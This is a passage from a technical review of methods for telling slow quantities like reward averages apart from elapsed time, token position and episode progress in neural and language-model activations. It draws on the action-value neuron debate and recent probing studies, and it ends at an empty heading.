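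Within-block shuffling reorders trials only inside each block of constant reward probabilities, so it preserves differences between blocks but destroys drift within them. A neuron whose activity drifts while the animal is learning can therefore match the real values better than the shuffled data do. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that tests using either within-block shuffling or previous spike counts still misidentified random-walk neurons and unrelated recordings as value-related.

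#### Allowing for a third variable

A surrogate test can show that activations and rewards are related, but not that the activations represent a reward rate. For example, the activations may only follow the agent's choices, which depend on reward. Redrawing the rewards doesn't settle this, because the agent would have made different choices if the rewards had been different.

Harris describes an approximate test that uses several runs. For each pair of runs i and j, the analyst linearly regresses run i's activations on the choice variables from both runs and keeps the residual. If choices explain the whole relationship between activations and rewards, this residual should fit run i's rewards no better than run j's. The analyst averages the difference in fit over all j to get one number per run, then uses a t-test to check whether these numbers have a mean of zero. The test assumes that choices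 affect the activations linearly and that the differences are distributed roughly symmetrically.

### The defence of action-value neurons

Shin and colleagues answered both objections with recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. They first checked how often each test gave false positives by pairing real behaviour with simulated neurons whose spike counts had about the same lag-1 autocorrelation as the recorded ones. The ordinary regression gave false positives for just over 10% of these neurons, about twice the chance level of 5%. Within-block shuffling still gave too many, but adding the spike counts from the previous three trials reduced the rate to the chance level. So did session permutation, pseudosessions and both kinds of phase randomisation.

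In the real recordings, pseudosessions and both kinds of phase randomisation found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. In all eight areas, every test found neurons that followed the value of the chosen action around the time the animal learned whether it had won a reward.

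Shin and colleagues also argued that session permutation is too strict for their experiments. The side with the higher chance of reward switched at every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials in every session. Two sessions therefore had either similar patterns of values or nearly opposite ones. If all blocks had the same length, the reward probabilities for one side in any two sessions would have a correlation of at least 0.94 or at most -0.94. A true value neuron would then correlate almost as strongly with values from other sessions as with values from its own, and the test would often fail to detect it.

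This argument is sound but does not apply everywhere. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein put the blocks of their simulated task in random order, which makes sessions less alike. Their test still detected 29% of true value neurons, compared with 42% for the ordinary regression. An analyst who controls an agent's environment can keep the test sensitive by varying the order and length of rich and lean periods between runs.

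The check on false positives is less convincing. The simulated firing rates had an autocorrelation of 0.8, which halves in about three trials. Matching the lag-1 autocorrelation of noisy spike counts, which averaged 0.19, does not guarantee a match at longer lags, and these matter most with blocks of 40 trials. A much slower drift, with an autocorrelation of 0.99 and 19% of the variance, would give the same value at lag 1. But after 20 trials the autocorrelation would still be 0.16, compared with almost zero for the simulated neurons.

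This probably explains why Shin and colleagues found phase randomisation reliable and Harris did not. Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons fluctuated around a fixed level, while Harris's drifted and shifted during the session. Which result applies to the real recordings depends on how much the recorded neurons drifted. Shin and colleagues also had to simulate the rats' choices with a fitted learning model, so their pseudosessions were not the exact test that Harris describes. They suggest that the model's omission of slow changes in motivation may be why the pseudosession test identified more value neurons than session permutation did.

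The session permutation results are therefore the study's best evidence, since they passed a test that was, if anything, biased against them. A remaining weakness is that the study used a binomial test, which treats neurons as independent, to decide whether an area had more value neurons than expected by chance. As The Transmitter notes, neurons recorded at the same time are not independent, so the evidence for each area is somewhat weaker than the test implies.

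Shin and colleagues found that many neurons followed the sum of the two action values, and that this sum had a stronger influence than the difference in all eight rat areas. Neurons that carried only policy would not produce this pattern. The researchers found a similar mixture of signals in monkeys whose options changed at random from trial to trial, so slow drift cannot explain it. But cues showed the monkeys what each option offered, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein would count responses to such cues as cue values rather than action values. Shin and colleagues conclude that most of these neurons carry mixtures of value and policy.

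Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that the standard method could not support the claims neuroscientists had based on it. They did not show that action-value neurons don't exist. Shin and colleagues made a good case that activity in several brain areas contains information about action values beyond what drift explains, but not that the brain computes a separate value for each action.

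## Elapsed time, token position, context length and episode progress

Variables that measure only how far a run has progressed, such as elapsed time and token position, change in much the same way in every run, so they correlate reliably with anything else that tends to rise or fall during a run. Unlike chance correlations, these correlations become more significant as an analyst collects more runs. Most networks carry some of these variables in their activations, where they often change more slowly than the quantity the analyst is looking for.

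### Four measures of how far a run has got

Elapsed time is the time since the run began, in seconds or in steps. Token position is a token's number in the sequence the model is processing. Context length is the number of tokens the model can use at the current step. Episode progress is the fraction of the run completed, or k/m at step k of an m-step run.

If a model writes texts of a fixed length at a constant speed, elapsed time, token position, context length and episode progress all increase linearly, so nobody can tell them apart. The table lists situations in which they differ.

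| Situation | Elapsed time | Token position | Context length | Episode progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software adds padding before a short text | Same | Higher, if the numbering counts padding | Same | Same |
| The oldest tokens drop out at a length limit | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, unless the software renumbers the rest | Stays at the limit | Keeps rising |
| A summary replaces the history | Keeps rising | Falls | Falls | Keeps rising |
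| A tool returns 5,000 tokens in one turn | One more turn | Jumps | Jumps | One more turn |
| The user replies after an hour | Jumps, in seconds | Same | Same | Same, if counted in turns |
| Step 500 in runs of 1,000 and 2,000 steps | Same | Same | Same | 50% and 25% |

Padding consists of filler tokens that let software process texts of different lengths together. In an agent that summarises its history whenever the context fills up, context length grows and then drops at each summary, while elapsed time keeps increasing.

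Elapsed time and token count diverge most often in conversations. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model generates tokens at a fairly steady rate, so the length of its output is a rough measure of time. The length of the user's input isn't, because a user may think for minutes over one line or paste a long passage in a second. The researchers gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which answer had taken longer to generate. With no timing information, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added token counts and false timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time. The two smallest models agreed with the timestamps in only 13% and 16% of cases, so they were mostly judging duration by length. Two models trained for reasoning followed the timestamps in 94% and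 99% of cases.

Episode progress differs from the other three because it depends on an end that the run hasn't reached. If every episode lasts 1,000 actions, a network can learn this and progress is just elapsed time on another scale. Otherwise the network can only predict it. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, define the progress of a model that has written k tokens of reasoning as

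k / (k + expected number of tokens still to come).

One experiment tested how uncertain the fraction completed is by stopping three models partway through mathematics problems and letting each continue eight times from the same point. The fraction completed differed from its average over the eight continuations by 5.9 and 6.5 percentage points in the two smaller models and by 2.7 in the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. Even a perfect prediction from the text so far would have an error of about this size.

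### How position enters the activations

A transformer combines information from different tokens through attention. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query well. Attention ignores word order unless the model's design adds position information. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to add it. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so the activations contain position from the start. Other models encode only the distances between tokens. ALiBi, used in BLOOM, subtracts from each match score a penalty that grows with the distance between the tokens. Rotary encoding, used in Llama, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to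 their positions, so the positions affect the match score only through the difference between them.

Transformer language models learn position even without positional encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 (lower is better). Small nonlinear probes detected no position information in the first layer but could estimate position within four layers. By the middle of the network, they were about as accurate as in the model with position vectors.

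Models without positional encoding likely get position information from causal attention, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over these tokens, and reads a value of 1 from the start-of-text marker and 0 from every other token, its output at position i is 1/i. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a causal transformer with no positional encoding can recover absolute position in its first layer. A signal such as 1/i drops by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.000004 between positions 500 and 501, which could explain why the probes of Haviv and colleagues were accurate early in a text but less precise later. Models without causal attention lack this signal. One such model, which sees the whole passage and fills in masked words, had a perplexity of 147 without positional encoding, compared with about 4 with it.

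*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the effect to similarity between nearby embeddings. A running average illustrates how causal attention could create such similarity. If the tokens' vectors are independent, the averages of the first i and first j tokens (i < j) have a correlation of √(i/j). This is 0.71 between positions 10 and 20 but 0.995 between positions 1,000 and 1,010. The average therefore changes more slowly as the text goes on, whatever the text is about. This may contribute to the position-dependent autocorrelation that Lubana and colleagues measured in real models.

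Rotary encoding doesn't keep absolute position out either. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions as predictors. This raised R-squared by 0.05 to 0.24 in the most affected attention head of each of three models. To make attention weights add up to 1, the model divides each one by a sum over all visible tokens, which has more terms later in the text. This accounted for 49% to 80% of the effect in the first five positions, depending on the model, and the rest came through the activations. The effect was small beyond the first 25 tokens, but it was measured in attention scores, so it doesn't limit how much position information a probe could read from the activations.

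Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured position in the activations directly. They split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t).

Here μ is the overall mean, pos_t is the average deviation from μ at position t across all texts, ctx_c is the average deviation from μ in text c across all positions, and the last term is the residual. In GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, the positional part traced a smooth spiral in about 11 or 12 dimensions. The positional part's largest spread in any direction was about 80% of the full activations' largest spread in GPT-2, about 30% in BLOOM, and 7% to 21% in Llama 2. The shape stayed smooth when BLOOM processed random tokens, so the smoothness doesn't depend on the content of the text.

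Newer designs may weaken the positional signal. Some models now apply rotary encoding only in layers that attend to nearby tokens and use no positional encoding in layers that attend to the whole context. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared otherwise similar models of 665 million parameters. A linear probe for which of 20 list positions an item occupied was 91.6% accurate when all layers had rotary encoding and 82.7% accurate when only the local layers did. A probe for the object paired with each item was about 99% accurate in both cases. List position is coarser than token position, but the result suggests that such designs reduce positional information without removing it.

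A recurrent network has no position numbers, but it can count by adding the same amount to its state at every step.

### Reading progress from a reasoning model

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models represent their own progress. They collected solutions to about 25,000 mathematics questions from each of three models, divided every solution into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from, using only the activation at that token. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best probe, in the middle of the largest model, was off by 1.1 parts on average.

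A probe that reads only token position would also predict progress much better than chance. If half of all runs last 1,000 tokens and half last 2,000, the same position corresponds to different progress in the two groups, but position still predicts progress with an R-squared of 0.76 over all tokens.

The researchers trained the probes on solutions of up to 16,000 tokens and also tested them on longer ones, where the best accuracy in each model fell to between 14% and 25%. A probe that relied on token position would fail in this way, because a position near the end of most training solutions comes proportionally much earlier in a very long one. Other probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the drop doesn't show that these probes relied on position.

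A more direct comparison used new solutions to benchmark problems. The baseline divided the current position by the average length of solutions for the same benchmark. The table shows the average error in percentage points for the two smaller models on solutions shorter than 16,000 tokens.

| Method | DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best of six probes | 15.7 | 19.2 |
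| Worst of six probes | 17.7 | 30.1 |
| Position divided by average length | 18.5 | 23.7 |

Always guessing 50% would be off by about 25 points on average if the test points were spread evenly over each solution. The best probes therefore captured only a little information beyond position and average length. In Qwen3, three of the six probes did worse than the baseline.

The researchers also trained the models to write progress percentages into their reasoning. The largest model had an average error of 16.1 points on mathematics and beat the position baselines. The two smaller models had errors of 28 points or more, which is probably worse than always guessing 50%. On puzzles outside mathematics, simple length baselines often beat the trained models. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probe results may partly reflect token position and expected length rather than an estimate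 of how much reasoning remains.

### Step numbers in a chain of reasoning

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that activations capture genuine reasoning progress. The researchers asked three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activation at the token just before each step's label. For each step number, they trained a linear classifier to separate that step from the others. Step 1 was separable with over 99% accuracy in every layer, and step 2 from the second layer on. Steps 3 to 5 needed deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy started at 58% to 77%, depending on the version, and passed 90% only after layer 6.

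The numbered format alone could have produced this result, since the text already contains the earlier labels. Sun and colleagues therefore let the model answer in any format and applied the same classifiers at natural breaks such as new paragraphs. At the best layer for each step, accuracy was 83% to 93%, and it was at least 84% in answers without numbered steps. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%. The original classifiers were also 85% to 100% accurate on harder mathematics and on exam questions from many subjects.

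These controls make it unlikely that the classifiers only detect labels, but they don't rule out token position. Step 4 comes later in the text than step 3 in every format and subject, so a classifier that partly used position would also transfer across them. The lower accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because with five equally common steps, a classifier that always output "no" would be right 80% of the time.

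The classifiers also seem to track the number of steps taken rather than the fraction completed. A typical solution has four steps in the instruction-tuned version and six in the base version, so step 4 is the last step in the former but only two thirds of the way through in the latter. Yet classifiers trained on one version usually recognised the same step number in another with over 90% accuracy. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of progress independent of absolute step number, but the labels were absolute step numbers, so good transfer suggests that the classifiers depend on them.

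The researchers controlled for length more carefully when predicting whether the final answer would be correct. The number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.65, while features of the late activations gave 0.85. The activations still gave 0.85 after they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so length explains little of this result.

### Why slowness methods find these variables first

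A ramp through 1, 2, ..., T has a variance of (T² - 1)/12 and changes by 1 at each step, which gives the delta value of about 12/T² mentioned earlier. Over 1,000 steps, an average of independent rewards with a = 0.05 has a delta value more than 8,000 times as large. Lengthening the average still leaves its delta value far above the ramp's, because as a shrinks towards zero, the average behaves increasingly like a random walk over the run, and a random walk of 1,000 steps typically has a delta value of about 0.008.

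Position need not appear as a straight line, and its shape matters.

| Signal over 1,000 steps | Delta value |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.000012 |
| Logarithm of position | 0.001 |
| Random walk (median) | 0.008 |
| Reward average, a = 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reward average, a = 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 divided by position | 0.18 |

The last row is the signal from the attention head that spreads its attention evenly. It ranks behind both reward averages because it changes abruptly over the first few tokens, although it changes extremely slowly after that. If a network converts this signal into something closer to position, the result changes slowly throughout.

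Noise in the ramp could make a reward average rank as the slower signal. White noise with about 5% of the ramp's variance raises the ramp's delta value to 0.10. But the reward average in the activations would probably be noisy as well. If each signal contains noise with 10% of its own variance, the ramp still has the lower delta value, at 0.18 compared with 0.27 for the average.

Position occupies several dimensions, so it can also fill several of the slowest outputs of slow feature analysis (SFA). When SFA overfits, it produces a series of cosine curves. If ten positional dimensions let it construct the first ten of these curves, all ten will come before either reward average, because even the tenth has a delta value of only about 0.001. Unlike overfitted curves, curves built from position persist on held-out runs.

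Low-pass filters have the same preference, since they let a ramp through almost unchanged.

### How reward histories become time indices

In regression on reward histories, the target can largely reflect elapsed time, although the analyst specifies it. The simplest cause is that any average that starts at zero climbs at first, even when the chance of reward is constant. If each action earns one unit with probability 0.5, an average with a = 0.02 has an expected value of 0.32 after 50 actions and 0.49 after 200. The standard deviation around this curve is at most 0.05, so when an analyst pools many runs, the climb accounts for 88% of the average's variance in runs of 100 actions and 69% in runs of 1,000. Any activation that rises early in a run and then levels off will match such a target well.

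The climb can also be in the activations themselves rather than an artefact of the analyst's formula, because a recurrent agent whose state starts at zero may compute exactly this average. A good match could then come from either a reward average that started at zero or a representation of elapsed time, and we can't tell which from the early part of the run.

Learning has a similar effect. Suppose a model in the two-option TextBandit task improves steadily over 1,000 trials, from guessing to always choosing the better option. The improvement then accounts for 29% of the variance of a reward average with a = 0.05, and 68% with a = 0.01, excluding any initial rise of the average from zero. Slower averages smooth out more of the randomness in individual rewards, leaving mostly the trend. An analyst who picks the learning rate that best fits a ramp-like activation will therefore tend to choose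 a very slow average and report a long memory for reward.

Cumulative reward is the extreme case of a variable confounded with elapsed time. If each of 1,000 actions earns one unit of reward with probability 0.5, the number of actions so far explains 99.4% of the variance of the running total across runs. A network unit whose activation correlates with total reward in such a task could equally well be encoding the number of actions.

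Runs of unequal length create another link between turn number and outcome, even if nothing changes within a run. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of successful runs, which last 20 turns, and failed runs, which last 40. Every turn after the 20th then comes from a failed run. A score equal to the turn number would rank a random turn from a failed run above one from a successful run 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The direction of this effect can vary. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents. In that analysis, failed runs were longer than successful runs from the same agent, but often shorter when different agents were compared on the same task.

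### When time belongs in the estimate

Some quantities should depend on elapsed time, so it isn't always a nuisance. An agent estimating a fixed chance of reward should weight all its rewards equally, so after the nth reward it should correct its estimate by 1/n of the error. To do this, it needs to know how many rewards it has seen, and an activation that counts them is part of computing the estimate.

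In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model to keep its output to a length given in the prompt. To do this well, the model has to track how many tokens it has used or has left. An analyst who dismissed that signal as mere token position would discard information the model uses to control its output length.

Real time matters when information goes out of date. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models in conversations where the right decision about calling a tool depended on how long ago the last message had arrived. The models often failed to account for the delay and relied too much or too little on old information. Token position can't measure this delay, because an hour's silence adds no tokens. *ChronoState* (2026) supplies the elapsed time to a language model through a hidden channel instead of the prompt, so that the model can determine whether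 its information is still usable. In such a model, tracking elapsed seconds is an intended function of a component.

For the agent with irregular rewards, whether to remove elapsed time depends on which quantity the analyst wants. If the episode has a fixed end, expected future reward depends on how many actions are left, but the recent reward rate doesn't. When rich and lean periods are equally common, the agent receives an average of 0.125 units per action, so it can expect about 125 units at the start of a 1,000-action episode and about 12.5 with 100 actions left. If the agent knows only this average rate, its expected future reward is an exact linear function of elapsed time, and removing everything that correlates with time from the activations would also remove all information about expected future reward.

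## Experiments and controls that tell a slow quantity from the passage of time

An analyst who has only recordings is limited to statistical controls, which remove whatever is predictable from position. Someone who can rerun the network can also choose rewards that are unrelated to position.

### Regressing out position

Suppose a direction in the activations carries only token position and noise, and correlates at 0.9 with position. Rewards became more frequent during the runs, so the reward average correlates at 0.8 with position. If the noise is unrelated to the rewards, the direction and the reward average have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The R-squared is 0.52, although the direction contains no information about reward beyond what position provides.

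To control for position, the analyst predicts both quantities from position and correlates the prediction errors, or residuals. This procedure, called residualising, gives the partial correlation

(r_sv - r_sp r_vp) / √[(1 - r_sp²)(1 - r_vp²)],

where s is the activation along the direction, v is the reward average and p is position. In the example, the numerator is 0.72 - 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the apparent link vanishes. If the direction also carried some information about reward, and the raw correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.72, the partial correlation would be 0.31.

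For a probe with many inputs, the corresponding measure is

partial R² = (R²_both - R²_position) / (1 - R²_position),

where R²_both comes from a model that uses position and the activations together. It is the share of the variance left over by position that the activations explain. Position alone explains 64% of the reward average in the example. With the raw correlation of 0.80, adding the activation raises this to 67.4%, and the partial R-squared is 0.034/0.36, or 0.09.

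A straight line is often too simple a model of position. When an average with a = 0.02 starts from zero, a line explains only 27% of the variance of its expected climb over 1,000 steps, and adding the square of position raises this to 56%. The rest of the climb could still be mistaken for a link with reward. It is safer to subtract the mean over runs at each step from both the activations and the reward average, which works whatever the shape of the effect. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted a mean in this way at each token position. The means should come from the training runs only. If five runs are pooled instead, subtracting their common mean gives any two of them a correlation of -0.25 at each step, even if they were unrelated before.

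Controlling for the wrong measure of time removes only part of the confounding. In the example, if the direction follows token position but the analyst controls for turn number, a partial correlation of 0.21 remains, even though the two measures have a correlation of 0.95. The baseline should therefore include token position, turn number and context length, unless rewards can influence them.

### Controlling too much

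Controls can also remove real signal. Suppose an activation equals the reward average plus noise of the same variance, so its R-squared is 0.50. If position accounts for 64% of the reward average's variance, controlling for position lowers the R-squared to 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, even though the activation carries the average.

The problem is worse when rewards influence the control variable. If an agent that earns more finishes sooner, its episode progress at a given step depends on its rewards, and holding progress fixed can hide a real effect or create a false one. The same happens with context length if the message reporting a reward is longer than the message reporting no reward.

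### Splitting the data

As with SFA, the analyst should split the data between whole runs, or between whole tasks if several runs attempt the same task. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer, and compared how often it missed two kinds of failure. When they split the data by problem, the miss rates differed by 3.7 percentage points after controls. But when they split it by attempt, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with a training attempt, and the difference rose to 8.5 points.

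### Probes compared with position and length

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studied how long a written plan affects a language-model agent. Llama-3.1-70B carried out household tasks in a text game and wrote a plan near the start. Mehta and Datta replayed the same actions and observations with and without the messages containing the plan, and measured the cosine distance between the activations from the two replays before each action. Averaged over 15 layers, the distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

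A probe could predict this distance from the step number alone, which was linearly decodable with an R-squared of 0.998 in layer 8 and 0.978 in layer 32. Mehta and Datta therefore compared a probe on layer 32 with a baseline that used only the step number and its square. They held out whole tasks and excluded the first action after the plan. The probe reached an R-squared of 0.847, against 0.575 for the baseline. After they removed the baseline's predictions, the partial R-squared was 0.566.

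The activations therefore carried information about the plan's influence that a quadratic in step number did not capture. But a quadratic may fit a fast decay poorly, and a separate mean for each step would be a stricter baseline. Layer 32 was also chosen using the full data set, which may have favoured the probe.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used control labels instead of a regression on position. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation as recovering if the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe for this label could do well by detecting position alone.

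One control gave all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by telling positions apart. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which question recovers. The table shows the AUC for each, measured on held-out questions and averaged over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
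|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random, fixed for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The activations clearly encode position, but position explains little of the real probe's success. Differences between questions could still explain it, because a probe that recognised easy questions would also beat both controls.

### When the task explains the result

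Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated differences between tasks from differences between runs, using records of two open models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. Probes used the activation at the end of the first, third, fifth and tenth turns to predict whether the run would fail. The baseline used only token position, its logarithm and the turn count.

In one of the models, the length baseline beat the best probe at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093 in AUC. But in comparisons limited to failed and successful runs of the same task, the baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503, where guessing gives 0.5, and the probes averaged 0.513. Length predicted which tasks were hard but gave almost no information about which attempt at a task would fail.

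The usual AUC hides this, because it compares every failed run with every successful one. If a share w of these pairs comes from the same task, then

AUC = w × (AUC within tasks) + (1 - w) × (AUC between tasks).

In this data set w was 0.00068, so performance within tasks barely affected the total. For example, if an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten, scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUC of 0.90, even though the score can't distinguish two attempts at the same task.

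A broken method does not explain the weak results within tasks, because a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000 and random noise scored near chance. The data also ruled out an AUC within tasks above about 0.554, but not a smaller effect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where a probe on activations from the first few tokens had an AUC of 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 within problems.

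Choosing a test point by its fraction of the run can also introduce an error, because that point depends on when the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor that reads agents' actions, and tested it a quarter of the way through each run. Its AUC was 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn number that gave it about as many turns to read. The quarter mark had leaked the run's final length, which alone gave an AUC of 0.614.

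Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step at which a failed attempt became unrecoverable, after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. Their baseline guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the way through each attempt, using a fraction fitted on other problems. It came within two steps of the right place in 46.9% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained on these steps, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the baseline by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes, so the activations may contain a little information beyond length. Label noise also limits how well any probe could score, because the researchers estimated each label from 4 to 16 continuations per step.

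Two other designs control for position more directly. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a separate probe at each time step of an agent's run, so no probe can use the step number to separate successes from failures. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) subtracts the accuracy gained from position alone, which it measures by hiding the brain signal at every position. It also checks that the position-only predictions vary between positions, because a model that always gives the same answer would make position seem to have no effect.

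### Rewards in counterbalanced order

Statistical controls work poorly when reward and position are closely linked, but an experimenter can break the link by choosing the rewards. Suppose half of an agent's runs go through lean, rich, lean and rich periods of 250 actions each, and the other half go through the reverse order. The average chance of reward over all runs is 12.5% at every step. If the reward average also starts at 0.125, its expected value is the same at every step, so controlling for position removes almost none of its variation. A direction that carries only position will be equally active at a given step whether the run is in a rich or a lean period.

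This schedule also distinguishes the reward rate from cumulative reward. Halfway through the second period, the average cumulative reward is 37.5 in runs that began with the lean period and 56.25 in runs that began with the rich one. The runs with the higher average total are now in the lean period, so a unit that tracked cumulative reward would differ between the two groups in the opposite direction from the reward rate.

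A stricter test is to train the probe on runs in which rewards become more frequent and apply it to runs in which they become rarer. If the probe tracks the reward average, its correlation with that average should stay positive. In the worked example, the position-only direction has a correlation of 0.72 with the reward average in the rising runs, which would become -0.72 in falling runs that mirror them.

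### Equal positions, different histories

One control is to compare runs that have the same length but different earlier text. *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives a model one of two instructions with the same number of tokens, so the probed token has the same position in both prompts. In the replays in *Plans Fade Fast*, the version without the plan is shorter, and Mehta and Datta list length and token position among the reasons their contrast can't be attributed to the plan's content.

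For the agent with irregular pay, consider two histories of 100 actions with ten rewards each. In the first, the rewards fall on every fifth action from the 51st to the 96th. In the second, the last reward stays on the 96th action and the other nine move to the first half. The histories match in position, total reward and time since the last reward, but an average with a = 0.05 that starts at zero ends at 0.166 in the first and 0.053 in the second. To keep everything else equal, the analyst can replay the same actions in both and change only the reward messages, which should all have the same number of tokens.

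Bulut cut off two small models' reasoning at various points and measured how often 1,024 more tokens led to the right answer. A sudden rise in this rate might mean that the reasoning had reached an insight, or only that the remaining work now fit into 1,024 tokens. To distinguish these, Bulut also gave the models fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. By the study's criteria, only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs contained a breakthrough that fresh attempts couldn't match.

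### Equal histories, different positions

The reverse design keeps the history but moves it to a later position by putting neutral text in front of it. In a small example from *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), some dictionary features fired on the word "I" at the start of sentences and appeared to mark pronouns. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, these features fired on the number instead, so they had been marking the first position.

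To apply this to the agent, an analyst can insert 500 tokens of filler before the first reward. Filler between rewards would also change how recent they are. The activation along a direction that follows token position should change, while the activation along one that follows the reward average should stay about the same. Several kinds of filler are better than one, since any text has some content of its own. In a model with rotary encoding, adding 500 to every position number instead of inserting tokens would not work as a test, because positions affect attention only through the differences between them.

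Padding can't test whether a slow quantity is a count of actions, because any added actions would have to be either rewarded or unrewarded, and either would change the average reward. Counterbalanced schedules can test for this instead.

### Redrawing the rewards

When rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, the analyst can stop a run at action 300, make ten copies and draw new rewards for each. Forty actions later, the copies have the same step number, but 87% of the weight in an average with a = 0.05 falls on the new rewards. If the copies also replay the same actions, any systematic difference between their activations comes from the rewards. The redrawn reward sequences can also serve as substitute data in a surrogate test.

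### Testing the method on a known answer

There is little reason to trust a method's findings if it has never recovered a known slow variable. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a known variable into text by pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along one of eight directions while it wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. The choice of direction was the hidden variable. At each token, it stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

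The hidden state can't be inferred perfectly from the text. An ideal observer who knew all the rules of the process would name the current state correctly 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new model was right 57.7% of the time, which should be compared with that 76.2% limit and with the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight states. The probe also predicted the ideal observer's probabilities with an R-squared of 0.49. If an agent has only noisy information about its rewards, a probe for its reward average should likewise be compared with the best estimate that information allows.

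Jerpelea also trained two control models. The first learned from ordinary text by the same writer and had a low R-squared. The second learned from text with the same eight directions, but the variable could jump to any state instead of only to a neighbour. This model reached an R-squared of 0.41 on the original documents. A model can therefore reach most of the 0.49 by recognising the current direction from recent text, without knowing how the states follow one another.

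The study also found a confound that applies to any slow variable. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But just after a switch, the activations may still contain traces of the previous state. Because the previous state is always a neighbour of the current one, these traces alone would produce a ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of each document before the first switch. The ring disappeared from the two largest principal components. A direct search still found a plane in which a ring explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders. In both control models, the true order did not fit unusually well.

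In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a test with known answers on six existing language models. The prompts were 20,000-token sequences of letters from 40 random processes with hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states with peak R-squared values of 0.83 to 0.99, whereas shuffled probabilities gave extremely low values.

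They also asked whether the models represent only next-letter probabilities. For two of their four families of processes, the activations predicted the hidden-state probabilities better than the exact next-letter probabilities did. In a third family, each set of probabilities is a linear function of the other, so no linear probe could tell them apart. The same problem arises with reward rate and time if the reward rate rises in a straight line in every run. No control can then separate them, so the experiment needs a different reward schedule.

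An analyst can also add known signals to existing recordings, with a reward average along one random direction in the activations and a function of position along another. The full analysis should detect the reward average and reject the function of position. The analyst can then weaken the reward average until the analysis misses it. The weakest average that the analysis still detects is the smallest effect that a negative result can exclude.

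### Changing the activations

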